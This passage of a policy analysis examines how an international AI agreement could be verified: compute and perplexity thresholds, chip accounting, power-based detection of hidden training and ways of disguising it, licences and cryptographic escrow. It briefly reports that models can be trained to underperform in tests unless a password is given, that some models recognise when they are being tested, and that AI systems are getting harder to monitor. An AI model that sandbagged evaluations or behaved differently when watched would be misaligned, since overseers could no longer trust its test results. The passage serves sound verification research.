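An AI agreement could follow this pattern by putting permanent monitors in the largest data centres, inspecting medium-sized ones at random and requiring only a declaration from small ones. This would concentrate money and intrusion where a violation would be easiest. But if a violator can combine several small sites to do prohibited work, that work could escape inspection, so inspectors would need some chance of visiting small sites too.

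The convention also bans more than inspectors routinely check. It forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, even one that is not on a schedule. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which the schedules did not then include. The attack was still illegal, and the parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the following year. An AI agreement could similarly ban a dangerous kind of model outright while limiting routine inspections to particular clusters, so that a gap in the list of clusters would not make a violation legal.

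### Where to set the threshold

Negotiators can define a threshold by what a model can do, by the computation used to train it or by the size of the cluster that trains it. Governments care most about capability, and MIRI would prefer to limit it directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training. Testing it afterwards is too late to prevent a dangerous model from being created, and the developer may have trained it to underperform in tests. Developers can estimate training computation in advance, but the Verifier has to examine their work to confirm the figure. A limit on cluster size is the easiest to check, since inspectors can count chips without reading any code, but developers can make up for a smaller cluster by training for longer.

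The MIRI draft combines limits on computation with a limit on clusters:

| Limit | Value | What it requires | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | No training run above it | Below the level at which MIRI expects danger with current algorithms, with a margin for better ones; slightly below models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ |
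| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | No post-training run above it, including any further training of models older than the agreement | Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025; nobody can stop the use of those with public weights, but states can prevent large modifications |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring for runs above it | Hobbyists would not reach it by accident; models of this size had so far appeared harmless |
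| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must be in declared, monitored facilities | Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many; still smaller clusters would be harder to find |

MIRI describes these numbers as best guesses. The cluster limit supports the other limits by making large secret runs slow. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, 73 days to reach the post-training limit of 10²³ and two years to reach 10²⁴. The cluster limit therefore hinders someone building a large new model much more than someone improving an existing one.

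### How thresholds lose their force

Better algorithms weaken any threshold based on computation. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty begins would take 10²² a little over four years later, and a developer could train it without permission. To give the same protection after three years, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of an H100. The agreement would then have to cover home computers, which MIRI doubts is possible and considers morally undesirable.

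Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold. MIRI's main answer is the ban on research. Its proposal would also let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. This is sensible, but the change would need approval from both the United States and China after 30 days, so either country could restore the old threshold by refusing.

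Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, the first and usually largest part of its training. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were turning to "reasoning" at the time of use, which undermines rules that treat the scale of pretraining as the main bottleneck. MIRI's definition of a training run includes later stages such as fine-tuning, so its thresholds avoid part of this problem, but they don't count the computation that a finished model uses for reasoning.

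Distributed training weakens limits on cluster size. If splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency, ten separate clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days, instead of the two years one cluster would take. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, and its memory limit is meant to make such training harder. A split run would therefore be illegal under the draft, but inspectors would still have to find out that ten ordinary-looking rooms were part of one project.

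Manufacturers can design chips to fall just under a limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips that exceeded set levels of both calculating speed and data transfer speed. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which transferred data more slowly and could legally be sold to China. The United States tightened the rule after a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. A limit on the total capacity of a cluster is harder to avoid, because many weak chips count as much as a few strong ones. Designers could still improve features that the formula for measuring capacity doesn't include.

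### Limiting models by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that doesn't depend on counting computation. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually appeared, the loss is −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Both are lower for better models. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

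In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity, or loss, of about 0.68 to 0.7. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

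Perplexity has an advantage over a FLOP threshold because a better pretraining algorithm lowers a model's perplexity even without extra computation. Tracking it would also have revealed the recent acceleration early. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which the company tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI eleven months at the earlier rate but would take about seven weeks at the later one, which leaves little time to negotiate the next limit.

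Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Davidmanheim points out that this gives its models lower perplexity per token, so they would appear closer to a fixed limit. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.50. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, and OpenAI employees replied that adjustment would not be difficult.

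In December, Anthropic's chief science officer raised more serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 in the same comparison, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

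Kaplan also thinks that developers could very easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Besides loss, Kaplan would track the capability of the fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

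Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same ratio held for other models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold for the leading companies' closed models, and developers facing a limit would have more reason to look for improvements that don't lower perplexity.

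In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still favour the limit as a start, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They want auditors who can read the training code and data, because otherwise the limit depends on the companies' good faith. They also worry that developers would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. That would be worse between states than between companies, because the victim of a violation would have less time to respond.

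A perplexity test measures only the model that the Prover presents, so a rival state acting as Prover could present a permitted model while training a forbidden one elsewhere. Perplexity might help the parties decide which declared models need closer attention, but they would still have to account for the chips that could train undeclared ones.

### Finding undeclared sites

The Verifier can begin its search for undeclared sites with the records of chip production and sales. Suppose manufacturers have delivered 1,050,000 AI chips to a state, which declares a million and can prove that it destroyed 20,000, leaving 30,000 unexplained. This is why MIRI would treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. It would also monitor the production of processors and memory and the final assembly of chips, and the Verifier could check each count against the others.

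A small error in these records could hide a large project. If records covering a million chips were off by 1%, the 10,000 missing chips could supply about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, 31 times MIRI's Strict Threshold. The IAEA has a similar problem at large plants that process plutonium, where small measurement errors can add up to more than a bomb's worth of material. Chips are easier to count because they are separate objects, often with serial numbers, so an exact count is possible in principle. But records of chips sold before the agreement may be scattered among resellers in several countries.

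Electricity use can show where missing chips might be. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a site with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment would be hard for grid operators and satellite analysts to miss. A site with 1,000 chips draws 1.4 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory. MIRI thinks that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. For smaller sites it relies on domestic authorities, which can demand reports, examine sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. These authorities are of little use if their own government is hiding the chips.

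The IAEA changed its rules after it failed to detect a secret uranium enrichment programme in Iraq. It had been inspecting declared nuclear material there, some of it at the Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered the secret programme, part of which was in other buildings at Tuwaitha. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which expanded what states must declare and where inspectors may go. A state that accepts it must give information about its uranium mines, manufacture of enrichment equipment, nuclear research and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can request access at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours if they are already at the site, and can take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

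Much of this would carry over to AI. States could declare their chip factories, suppliers of networking equipment and every building at a data centre, and a Verifier could look for inconsistencies among the declarations. But a finished training run leaves no residue like the one that lets inspectors detect uranium enrichment with a wall swab long after it has stopped. Inspectors who arrived late would therefore depend much more on records and on people willing to talk. The protocol is also voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline it. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid that weakness by making access to undeclared sites a condition of joining, but fewer states might then join.

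## Choosing which stages of AI development and use are checked

Because a finished training run leaves little trace, the parties need to decide when in a model's life to check, as well as where. They could check the supply of chips, the training of a model, its fine-tuning, its use in data centres or its installation in devices such as drones. Checks at each stage offer a different kind of control and burden different people.

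| Stage | What a rule can achieve | Evidence the Verifier needs | Who bears most of the cost | What the check cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Limits how much computation a state can do | Production, sales and import records; counts of chips | A few chipmakers and their host states | What any chip is doing |
| Training | Keeps some models from existing | Data, code and records of the run, or measurements of the chips | Large developers | What people will do with the model |
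| Fine-tuning | Keeps permitted models from gaining forbidden abilities | Control of every copy, and records of changes | Developers of all sizes | Changes to copies outside the controlled sites |
| Inference in data centres | Limits who may use a model, and for what | The model's identity; some requests and answers | Operators, and users who lose privacy | Use on hardware outside the agreement |
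| Models in devices | Limits what a weapon or robot may do by itself | The device's design, its installed model and logs of its use | Armed forces and manufacturers | Whether the owner changed the software afterwards |

### The case for checking early

The first two stages involve few sites and large computations. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP occupies about 3,200 chips for 90 days, based on the figures in the previous section. Once the model exists, someone can ask it a harmful question in seconds, using a few chips.

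Harack and colleagues add a strategic argument for checking development more closely than use. Suppose two rivals believe that only developing new models, not using existing ones, can change the balance of power between them. They could agree to develop models only in large data centres at known locations, and let their armies run finished models in sealed containers at secret locations. The Verifier would watch development closely and learn little about the armies. A state that began to leave the agreement would expose its data centres to attack, which gives it a reason to stay. But its rival would gain less from striking first, because some of the containers would probably survive. The argument draws on a theory of war in which bargaining over the sources of power helps states avoid sudden shifts in power that could lead to fighting.

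This depends on the rivals' belief being right. If a state could gain a decisive advantage by running a million copies of a permitted model to carry out cyberattacks or engineer weapons, it would not need to develop a new one, and the Verifier would be monitoring the wrong facilities.

To check a training rule in detail, the Verifier needs to know what went into the run. Harack and colleagues describe a training plan, which lists the data, algorithms and settings, and a training transcript, which records how the model changed as it learned. The Verifier can examine the plan before the run starts. Later it can repeat parts of the run from the transcript to confirm that they produce the same model. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original. The plan and transcript also contain some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

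A cruder rule requires much less information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the large updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code. The rule would also hinder anyone who wanted to train a large permitted model there. Harack and colleagues doubt that such blunt measures could enforce a complete ban.

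### What a rule on model creation cannot do

A training rule can affect what a model is able to do, but it can't separate lawful from unlawful uses of the same ability. For example, a bank's security team might ask a model to find flaws in the bank's payment software in order to fix them, and a thief might make the same request in order to steal. Harack and colleagues point out that the model can't distinguish the two requests, because the words are identical. A training rule that removed the skill would leave the bank less able to find the flaws, while one that permitted it would help the thief.

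A rule about inference can depend on who is using the model. For example, the parties could let only approved security companies use a model's hacking skills, and show each other that they enforce the restriction. This might work reasonably well against criminals, but it would be much weaker between governments, because an intelligence agency could find software flaws through an approved company and keep them for its own attacks. To detect this, the Verifier would have to learn what the agency did with the model's answers, which no check on a data centre would reveal.

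### Using one stage to help check another

Strict rules at an early stage can reduce the Verifier's work at later stages. Suppose a state has trained only ten large models, all with the Verifier's approval, and can show that no copies have left its guarded data centres. At the inference stage, the Verifier then only has to confirm that each data centre is running one of the ten. It can do this by checking the model's fingerprint, a short string computed from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the model. Without the training rule, the Verifier would have to test every model it found.

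Controlling training data might make some later checks unnecessary. If a model had never learned anything useful for making weapons, its developer could publish it with less concern about who used it. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether current methods could make a model robustly safe in this way, even if a capable team tried.

Other people can fine-tune a published model to add what its developer left out. Small changes need little computing power, so nobody can supervise them once copies have spread. The parties could keep every copy in a few guarded places, but then developers could not publish their models. Alternatively, developers might build models that take about as much computing power to fine-tune as to train from scratch. Early experiments have had some success, but Harack and colleagues note that users of such a model could not correct dangerous faults they found in it. Evaluators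 would also lose one of their main ways of uncovering a model's hidden abilities.

### Rules written for pretraining

Caputo and Kaplan observed a shift towards reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of use, which weakens any limit that counts only pretraining. Under such a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning and still comply, although the total is almost five times the limit.

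Negotiators can avoid this by counting all training, as the MIRI draft does, but the count then has to include every run that contributed to a model. Five runs of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP are each within the limit, but if each continues from the last, they produce a model that took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The Verifier therefore needs to know which weights every run started from. One rule that Harack and colleagues consider would require developers to take a new model's random starting weights from a source that the Verifier can check, so that they could not pass off an older model as a new one.

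Even this count leaves out the computation used when a model is run. A permitted model may solve harder problems without further training if it can reason for 100 times as long. The parties could limit each user's computation, but they would have to identify the users and stop one person from opening many accounts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on pretraining but acknowledges that future agreements may have to focus on later stages.

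Checking inference instead would lose much of the advantage of early checks. Inference takes place at more sites and involves more private information, and a small amount of it can do serious harm. If someone needed 50 requests to design a weapon, a Verifier that examined a random 1% of all requests would have only about a 40% chance of seeing any of those 50. According to Harack and colleagues, most existing techniques for proving that an answer came from the declared model are many times slower than producing the answer.

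### Telling training from inference

An agreement that limits training but leaves inference mostly free needs a way to tell them apart. Both run the model forwards, but training also works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The speed of the chip's memory probably limits the update, so the chip briefly draws less power during this step.

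The chip's own sensors can pick up these differences. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded power, temperature, memory use and other readings once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The readings pass through software that the Prover may control, so the method needs hardware that stops the Prover from faking them.

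In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69%, and tested the classifier on each disguise without having trained it on that one. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the fourth, which hid brief updates to a small set of weights among long stretches of inference. An extra rule based on the dip in power raised this to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed it with this disguise in mind.

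Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they might miss a disguise nobody had anticipated. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings with a current probe on the power supply of one H200 chip, using a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson hid training by alternating it with inference, running the two side by side, varying or padding the timing of its steps, or lowering the chip's power limit.

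The detector scored each five-second window of current by how much it differed from the declared work. Kimpson set the alarm level so that 5% of the windows in a separate recording of declared work exceeded it. At that level, the detector flagged every window of side-by-side training and at least 99.9% of windows for each of the other disguises. On the day set aside for testing, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle ones.

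Kimpson also ran the detector continuously, with an alarm whenever it flagged three of five successive windows. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden by alternation, which lasted between five seconds and four minutes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip generated text for only 29 minutes of that time and was idle for the rest. The detector raised no false alarms during those 29 minutes, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate of about six an hour.

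The method's weak point is the set of recordings the detector learns from, because the Verifier must make them on the Prover's chip. If the recordings leave out some permitted work, such as idling, the alarm may sound almost constantly, but the Verifier will at least know that something is wrong. Sabotage of the recordings can go unnoticed. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the detector missed all of the best-hidden training and raised no extra false alarms. It still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so a Verifier who tested it with an ordinary training run would have thought it was working.

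An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time the chip was doing undeclared work unrelated to AI, so running an undeclared weather forecast would probably set it off.

It is hard to estimate a detection probability for a data centre from these results. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 an hour. The Verifier could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once. But a newly installed permitted model would do the same if it was missing from the recordings. A real operator might run dozens of models under changing loads, and the Verifier would have to record them all. Kimpson did not test a model spread across several chips, or an opponent who adapts the disguise to the detector. The study is good evidence that training and inference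 draw distinguishable currents on an H200, which justifies repeating the test on a whole rack of chips.

Reinforcement learning may make training harder to distinguish from inference. The model spends much of a run generating attempts at a problem, which is inference, before the developer's software updates its weights. Gargiulo and Kulp had to slow training considerably to mix inference into it, but reinforcement learning produces a similar mixture without that loss of speed. Neither they nor Kimpson recorded any reinforcement learning runs.

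A single power meter for a whole site would be simpler than a probe on every chip. The Verifier would learn little from the size of the load, since *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that the load of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents does not by itself identify it as an AI facility. Changes in the load over time may be more useful, because in most large training runs the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle.

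In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that checks for this rhythm. Taking only two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small trials, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93–267% more computation.

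These detection rates come entirely from simulated power data. In the standard simulation, the main training run had 90% of the site's peak computing power, but a cautious state could give a secret run much less. Other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

Power readings are a poorer guide to how much computation took place. The energy used per operation depends on the voltage, the data and the number format, all of which the Prover controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers measured this variation on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. It fell to 5.9% under the tightest extra restrictions they considered, which included letting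 the Verifier repeat the declared work. If that figure held for a site with 100,000 H100s, hidden work could use the equivalent of 5,900 chips, more than enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

### Testing the finished model

Testing a finished model can reveal forbidden training data more reliably for some abilities than for others. If the parties have banned data about a secret method of making a nerve agent and the model can describe the method, its developer almost certainly used the data. A more general ability, such as planning a chemical synthesis, is weaker evidence because a model might arrive at dangerous insights from widely known science, as Harack and colleagues warn.

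A model that fails to describe the method in a test may still be able to describe it, because developers can train a model to perform badly unless the question contains a password. A state trying to deceive a Verifier would have a strong incentive to do this. The Verifier must also be sure that the model it tests is the one the state uses.

Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before their release, reported in December 2026 that one model often considered that it might be under test. Such a model may behave just as well when nobody is testing it, but evaluators can no longer assume this, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor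 are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

This problem is more serious for a treaty than for a company testing its own model, because a state that wanted to cheat could train a model to recognise the Verifier's tests. Evaluations are therefore better at catching violations than at proving compliance.

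Tests of a model are more convincing alongside records of its training. Harack and colleagues suggest combining three steps: checking the training plan, proving that the plan produced this particular model, and testing the model itself. Checking the plan matters because it might contain data or code meant to teach the model to hide an ability. Even then, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the parties need a separate analysis to establish that a given score corresponds to the danger they are worried about. For example, a model that scores below the limit on a set of biology questions might still help a terrorist who asks different ones.

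### Why weapons are hardest

Harack and colleagues rate AI-enabled weapons as very hard to verify because of a combination of technical and political problems. Inspectors can return to a data centre, which stays in one place, but a drone moves and its owner can change its software. Inspectors might spend a year examining 10,000 drones, only for the owner to install different software on all of them overnight. Almost any detail of a drone's design could also help an enemy to defeat it.

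The Prover could try to show that the AI in a drone has no physical means of firing its weapon. Inspectors would have to study the hardware, possibly on every drone of that type, and would learn much else about it. The proof would also be incomplete, because an automated system elsewhere could send the order to fire by radio. Depending on radio would still limit the drone somewhat, since an enemy can jam the signal. The Prover could instead show that the drone has too little memory or computing power to operate alone, but this would reveal just as much about its design.

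Another approach is to test the model in a data centre and then confirm that the drone contains only that model. This would solve the problem of software changes if each drone could produce a trustworthy fingerprint of its model, ideally even after a crash, so that captured wreckage could serve as evidence. Harack and colleagues know of nobody who has built the necessary hardware, and they guess, optimistically, that building it would take several years of focused work.

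Rules about how an army uses its drones are even harder to check. Each drone could keep a sealed log for the parties to analyse after the war, but a log of a mission lasting months might not fit on board. Programmers would also have to turn the laws of war into tests that software could apply to the logs. If people read the logs instead, they would learn how the army fights.

A rule that applies early in development offers little help, for the same reason as with hacking. A model that recognises vehicles from the air can guide a missile or count traffic, so a ban on training such models would affect much more than weapons.

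## Scheduling the checks and bringing the regime in by steps

A drone's sealed log that nobody reads until the war is over is an extreme case of a late check. Checks on data centres could come much sooner, but seldom during the activity, so negotiators have to decide how much delay to allow. They also have to decide the order in which the checks come into force, because no state will accept or install all of them on the first day. A nervous government will ask for time on both questions, but a late check can still use evidence recorded during the activity, whereas if checking starts late, there may be no record of what happened before.

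### From the activity to the response

Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments in verification. The Prover applies a rule, for instance by stopping a training run below the limit. It then gives the Verifier a commitment, which fixes its account of what it did. Later the Verifier checks the account, and if it is false, the other parties respond. Some gaps between these moments have technical causes, since it may be impossible to check inference on a large scale while a data centre is answering requests. Other gaps have political causes. Both sides may insist on examining sensitive records only in a neutral data centre, which will have limited capacity, so checks may have to wait.

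The Verifier wants short gaps between checks because a violation can continue through each one. If a forbidden run would give a lasting advantage after 180 days, and the other side needs 60 days to respond, the commitment and the check must both happen within the first 120 days.

The Prover may want a later check because some secrets lose value with age. An enemy can't use the old position of a mobile data centre that has since moved, and a training method is worth less once competitors have found it too. Delay doesn't help with secrets that keep their value, such as the address of an underground bunker, so a Verifier can reasonably ask which secret a delay protects and how long that secret will matter. A Prover may sometimes prefer an early check, because in a mutual agreement each state is also waiting for news of the other, and quick exchanges leave less time to benefit from cheating.

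The commitment reveals nothing by itself, so the Prover gives up little by making it on the day of the activity. Until it commits, the Prover can adjust its records to fit whatever it learns the Verifier knows. A sensible schedule would therefore set the deadline for the commitment within hours of the activity, even if the check comes months later. But Harack and colleagues warn that sealed evidence may be false if nobody ever opens part of it, at random or on challenge, and that a long delay leaves false evidence undetected for longer.

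### Checks before use

With a licence, the check comes before the activity. A chip, or a cabinet of chips, runs at full speed only while it holds a signed permission that expires after a set time. Intel already sells some processors on this principle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

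The length of the licence limits how much forbidden work a state can do before anyone can refuse a renewal. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 10,000 chips perform just over 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ in seven. If the training limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, this site could complete a forbidden run under a monthly licence, but a weekly licence would expire before the run finished.

Before each renewal, the issuer can send the chip a new string to encrypt with the chip's private key, so that a state can't collect months of licences in advance. A late request could prompt an inspection, but AI chips break down often enough that a missing request alone is poor evidence of tampering.

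The choice of issuer is more sensitive, because a rival that issued the licences could switch off the Prover's computing in a crisis. Ansari expects many states to find that power unacceptable. Harack and colleagues point out that the Prover could run the licensing system itself in full view of the Verifier. The Verifier would then see a bad licence but could not stop it.

Jointly held encryption keys allow states to check a model after training but before use. Equipment at the data centre encrypts the finished model under two keys, one from each state, before the model leaves. The model then goes to a neutral data centre, where software tests it without showing it to either side. If it passes, the Verifier hands over its key and the Prover decrypts its own copy, without the Verifier ever holding a readable one.

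A Prover that has spent a billion dollars on a model will want to clear up any discrepancy quickly, which Harack and colleagues count as an advantage. But a Verifier acting in bad faith could invent discrepancies to keep a rival's best model locked for months. If the agreement collapsed during the check, the Prover would presumably have to train the model again. The agreement would probably need to set a deadline for the tests and appoint a neutral referee. The keys also can't prevent every leak, because the model's answers have to leave the data centre in readable form, and someone might reconstruct much of the model from them.

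### Committing now and revealing later

When a check comes long after the activity, the Verifier needs assurance that the evidence hasn't changed since. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes how a state could declare all its sensitive sites at once but reveal them one at a time. The paper uses the example of North Korea, where a full list of nuclear sites could give the United States targets if talks collapsed.

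The Prover writes a record for each site and puts it through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. If the Prover later changes one character of the record, the string no longer matches, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same string. The string also hides the record if the record is hard to guess. If the record gave only a number of chips, a rival could hash every number up to a million and look for a match, so the Prover adds a long random number. The Prover also includes a random number from the Verifier, which proves that the Prover computed the string after receiving that number.

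The Prover then hashes the strings in pairs and repeats this with the results until one string, the root, remains. It publishes only the root. With four sites, A to D, the root combines one string made from A and B with another made from C and D. To open D, the Prover hands over D's record, C's string and the combined string for A and B. The Verifier recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. A match shows that D's record was in the original declaration, and the Verifier learns nothing about the contents of A, B or C. *Managing Sensitive Information for Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Glaser, 2021) includes a sample declaration in which the entries for one site are readable while other items remain 64-character strings.

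A record can also contain a further commitment, which lets the Prover reveal a site's location and purpose first and its inventory shortly before the inspectors arrive.

How much such openings prove depends on how the Verifier chooses them. Suppose a state has committed to records of 200 sites, ten of them false. The Verifier opens 20 records at random, and inspectors who visit those sites can always tell whether each record is true. The chance of missing all ten false records is (180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191), or 0.34. Each factor is the chance that one more false record is among the 180 left unopened. The Verifier therefore has about a 0.66 chance of finding at least one false record. Opening another 20 at random would raise this to 0.90.

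The calculation fails if the Prover chooses the order. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that are already known or less sensitive. A state that chose the order could leave its ten false records until after the other 190.

Opening all 200 records would still reveal nothing about a site that the state had left off the list, because a commitment fixes only what the state wrote. Philippe and colleagues partly address this by giving every point on a map grid its own entry in the declaration, whether or not it contains a site. Their grid for North Korea has 151,200 points, of which they expected only 100 to 200 to be declared sites. A state hiding a site would declare it as an empty point. If the Verifier opened 20 of the supposedly empty points at random, it would have about a 0.01% chance of picking the hidden site, and would still have to inspect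 the location.

The first clue therefore has to come from outside, for example from a satellite. The Verifier can then name the coordinates and ask the Prover to open the declaration at that point. If the declaration lists the site, a routine inspection can follow later; otherwise, the parties need a special inspection. The Prover can't add the site after the Verifier has asked about it, so it has a reason to list everything at the start.

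An AI agreement could improve on this design because chips often have serial numbers. If each serial number had its own place in the declaration, a Verifier with the manufacturer's sales records could pick a delivered chip and ask where the state declared it to be. This would help expose diverted chips, but not chips from a secret factory.

The method also works for things that change. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each new commitment should include the previous one, so that a state can't rewrite its history. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) applies this to individual warheads. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments recording its movements and other changes, with a proof that every change obeys the treaty. The design combines American and Russian hash functions so it remains secure if either one is sound. The team showed a prototype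 to the US State Department in 2023.

Perry assumes that the two countries' own warhead databases are accurate, because an error could mean that a weapon has been lost, and keeping a second, false database would be risky. A cloud company has a similar reason to keep good records, since it uses them to bill its customers. A secret government project has no customers to bill, so its records deserve less trust.

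### Ways to begin with part of the regime

According to Harack and colleagues, parties to arms-control deals and civil-war settlements particularly fear a sharp shift in power against them while they carry out the deal. This fear makes it attractive to reveal secrets gradually, as escrow allows, and also leads states to introduce the regime itself by steps. If a state reveals everything at once, its rival can take a benefit of, say, 10 and leave the deal. If both reveal a tenth at a time, a rival that leaves after the first exchange gains only 1 and loses the other nine exchanges. The last exchange lacks this protection unless the agreement remains worth keeping afterwards.

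Monitoring could begin with the newest chips. They matter most for AI, and many of them support confidential computing, so the Verifier can check them with less risk to the Prover's secrets. But suppose a state has 400,000 new chips and 600,000 older ones that are a third as fast. Monitoring the new chips would cover two-thirds of its computing power, but the older ones could do about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. This step would therefore give inspectors experience but could not enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

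Temporary exemptions let a state keep a few sites or computing jobs out of view at first. Unlike the permanent exemptions discussed earlier, they would shrink over time, perhaps from 20 sites to 10 after a year and none after three. Other parties could get some idea of how much computing goes to military work from the number and size of the requests. A government will want to extend an exemption that suits it, so it is safer for exemptions to end automatically unless every party agrees to renew them.

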